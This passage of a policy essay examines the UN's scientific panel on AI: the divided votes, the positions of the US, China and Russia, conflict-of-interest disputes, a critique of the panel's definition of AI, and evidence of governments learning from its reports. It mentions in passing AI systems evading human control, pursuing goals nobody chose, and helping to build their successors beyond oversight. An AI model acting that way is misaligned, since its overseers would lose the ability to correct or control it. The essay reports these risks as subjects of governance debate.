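The General Assembly appointed the panel by majority and not by consensus, as the IPCC would have had to, so the American objection changed nothing about its membership or its work. Two of the 40 experts are American academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, and two are Chinese, Song Haitao and Wang Jian, according to Lederer, in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. (Some 72 of the 193 members did not vote at all, so 117 votes is also less than overwhelming support.)

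The November vote was on a Russian draft in the Second Committee, which handles economic questions. The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI in development and also dealt with support for the panel and the dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the result as 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, while the Russian online newspaper Век's *Российская резолюция об искусственном интеллекте одобрена во Втором комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions.

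The 57 opponents included many of the panel's strongest supporters. The European Union had welcomed the panel in both earlier debates, but Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN review of digital policy before the talks had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Only the American objection, that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, was about AI itself. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part in the next dialogue.

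Russia presented the vote as a victory over Western resistance. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Алешин, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations. Governments were voting on who should run the discussion of AI and on Russia's part in it, so the 57 votes against are not evidence that 57 governments reject the science.

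### What China wants from the panel

China gave its reasons at both UN meetings on the panel in 2026. In February its delegate asked the experts to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computers, data and skills. In June the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly, and UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records a longer Chinese statement. The delegate supported the panel's independence and said the world did not want an "AI Iron curtain". The delegate also asked for open-source technology and practical, "actionable" recommendations, and no American delegate spoke.

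The Chinese statement contains almost nothing about danger. In it, China argues for access to technology, addressing the developing countries whose support it wants, at a time when American export controls restrict its own access to advanced chips. China was also building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a proposed headquarters in Shanghai. By July, 29 countries had signed an agreement to set it up. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion in which participants noted that the organization had no Western members and few African ones, and some thought it was more about appearances than commitments.

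Neither China's support for the reports nor the American refusal proves what either government believes about their warnings. Backing a panel that cannot bind anyone commits China to little and earns it goodwill. India's delegate also supported the panel in June, but warned that risks should not become its only subject.

Many of these governments also wanted recommendations, which the co-chairs refused to give. When Uruguay, speaking for more than 130 developing countries and China, asked what recommendations the panel was considering, Bengio answered that it would make none, because otherwise it "would be very quickly politicized". Making no recommendations protects the panel from Washington's charge that it is regulating AI, but it disappoints the governments that support the panel most.

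### Conflicts of interest and a disputed definition

Ukraine, like the United States, has criticised the panel. It abstained in February because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, who it said had close ties to Russian institutions and a senior role at a leading state-owned bank. The other 39 members also have employers, and many of them work with technology companies. At the June briefing, the European Union's delegate asked how the panel managed these affiliations and kept outside organisations out of its deliberations (*EU Statement*, 2026).

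Maria Ressa replied that members disclosed their conflicts of interest continually, not only when they joined. The panel also had confidentiality rules and strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents. She distinguished interest from interference, and said members raised any concern about undue influence openly among themselves. This is a weakness because outsiders can't check disclosures that only the panel has seen. Britain had asked the panel in February to publish its working procedures, and in June it asked whether the panel would publish its methods. The co-chairs did not answer that question at the meeting.

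Before publication, each member of the panel could read the whole preliminary report and refuse to endorse it, and the panel would have printed the objection at the end. No member objected, and an objection could not have stopped the report. Ressa admitted that agreement among 40 people had a drawback. She told governments to treat the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Critics of consensus have the same worry about the IPCC.

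Despite these assurances, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in an article a week after the preliminary report that it did not establish the panel's independence. Dignum had sat on the UN group that proposed the panel, so she is hard to dismiss as an enemy of the project. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

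A tie to a donor doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, and the panel's conclusions have hardly been favorable to the companies. But the IPCC went more than twenty years without a conflict-of-interest policy and then had to write one after a scandal, which suggests that a general assurance is not enough. The AI panel could avoid some of that trouble by publishing its members' disclosures now, while the stakes are lower.

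Eryk Salvaggio argues that the UN panel overlooks the people behind AI, and he bases this on how it defines the technology. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Salvaggio notes that the OECD removed both phrases in 2023 and that the EU's AI Act restored only "designed to operate". The panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from experience, without mentioning objectives or the people who set them. Salvaggio expects the panel's definition to shape policy for years.

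There is a reasonable case for the newer wording. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and don't write out their goals, so "human-defined objectives" would poorly describe a system that pursues a goal nobody chose, which is the problem the panel investigated in its September brief. But the panel could have kept "designed" and still been accurate, because companies decide how much autonomy to give their systems.

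Salvaggio also thinks warnings of catastrophe are free advertising for AI companies, since they make the products sound powerful. Kratsios believes such warnings hold the industry back. The panel can't satisfy both by changing its tone.

### Looking for learning in official texts

If governments had learned from these reports despite the politics, their own documents should contain some evidence of it. The best evidence would be an official American or Chinese text that cites one of the reports as a reason for a decision, but no prominent US federal or Chinese policy document from 2025 or 2026 seems to do so.

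Texts that describe the same dangers are easier to find. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that the most powerful systems might create new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with making biological or chemical weapons. It told the government's AI testing centre to evaluate models for these risks. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which officials designate the most capable models through a classified process, and developers can voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order rules out compulsory licensing and does not mention testing. Even so, the government's interest in early access suggests that it thinks the risks are real.

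This is official understanding at the third depth, planning and spending, from a government that had rejected the joint reports. But the reports probably didn't produce it. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023 had covered AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons before the first joint report came out. American officials can also test models themselves and talk to the companies that make them. Biden's order had also mentioned AI systems evading human control. Trump's plan did not list that danger, though it called for research on controlling AI. The dangers that both presidents covered resemble familiar threats from spies and terrorists.

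California provides better evidence. Participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues said the state's rules on reporting AI incidents drew on the International AI Safety Report and a report the state had commissioned. Most of the leading American AI companies are based in California, so its rules affect the same firms that federal rules would. The international report may therefore have influenced American law without the federal government's support.

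The participants said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and affect how officials there track problems. This would be important if true, but the speakers were anonymous, and the categories are natural enough that Chinese drafters could have arrived at them independently. A Chinese government framework published in September 2025 also covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. But China had already called for keeping AI under human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, before the reports appeared. The participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers were taking catastrophic risks seriously yet.

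A question from Russia's delegate at the June briefing is a small piece of evidence. The delegate asked the co-chairs how people could keep oversight of AI when models were beginning to help create their successors. This is a technical question about one of the least familiar risks, and Russia had no obvious diplomatic reason to ask it. It shows that someone in the delegation had followed the subject, though not that they had learned about it from a joint report.

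Attention to AI has spread. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in September 2026 raised AI, compared with five in 2022, and that more delegations mentioned AI than climate change. The panel had published its brief on the OpenAI incident that same week. But the incident had made news without the brief, and ChatGPT alone would explain much of the increase.

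*AISN #82* reports that the United States and China also began a dialogue on AI that month, around President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The American government had refused to back a report that China supported and had voted against a panel with two Chinese members, but it was willing to discuss AI with China directly. Officials from the two countries using the reports' definitions or test results in those talks would be much stronger evidence of learning than any vote in New York.
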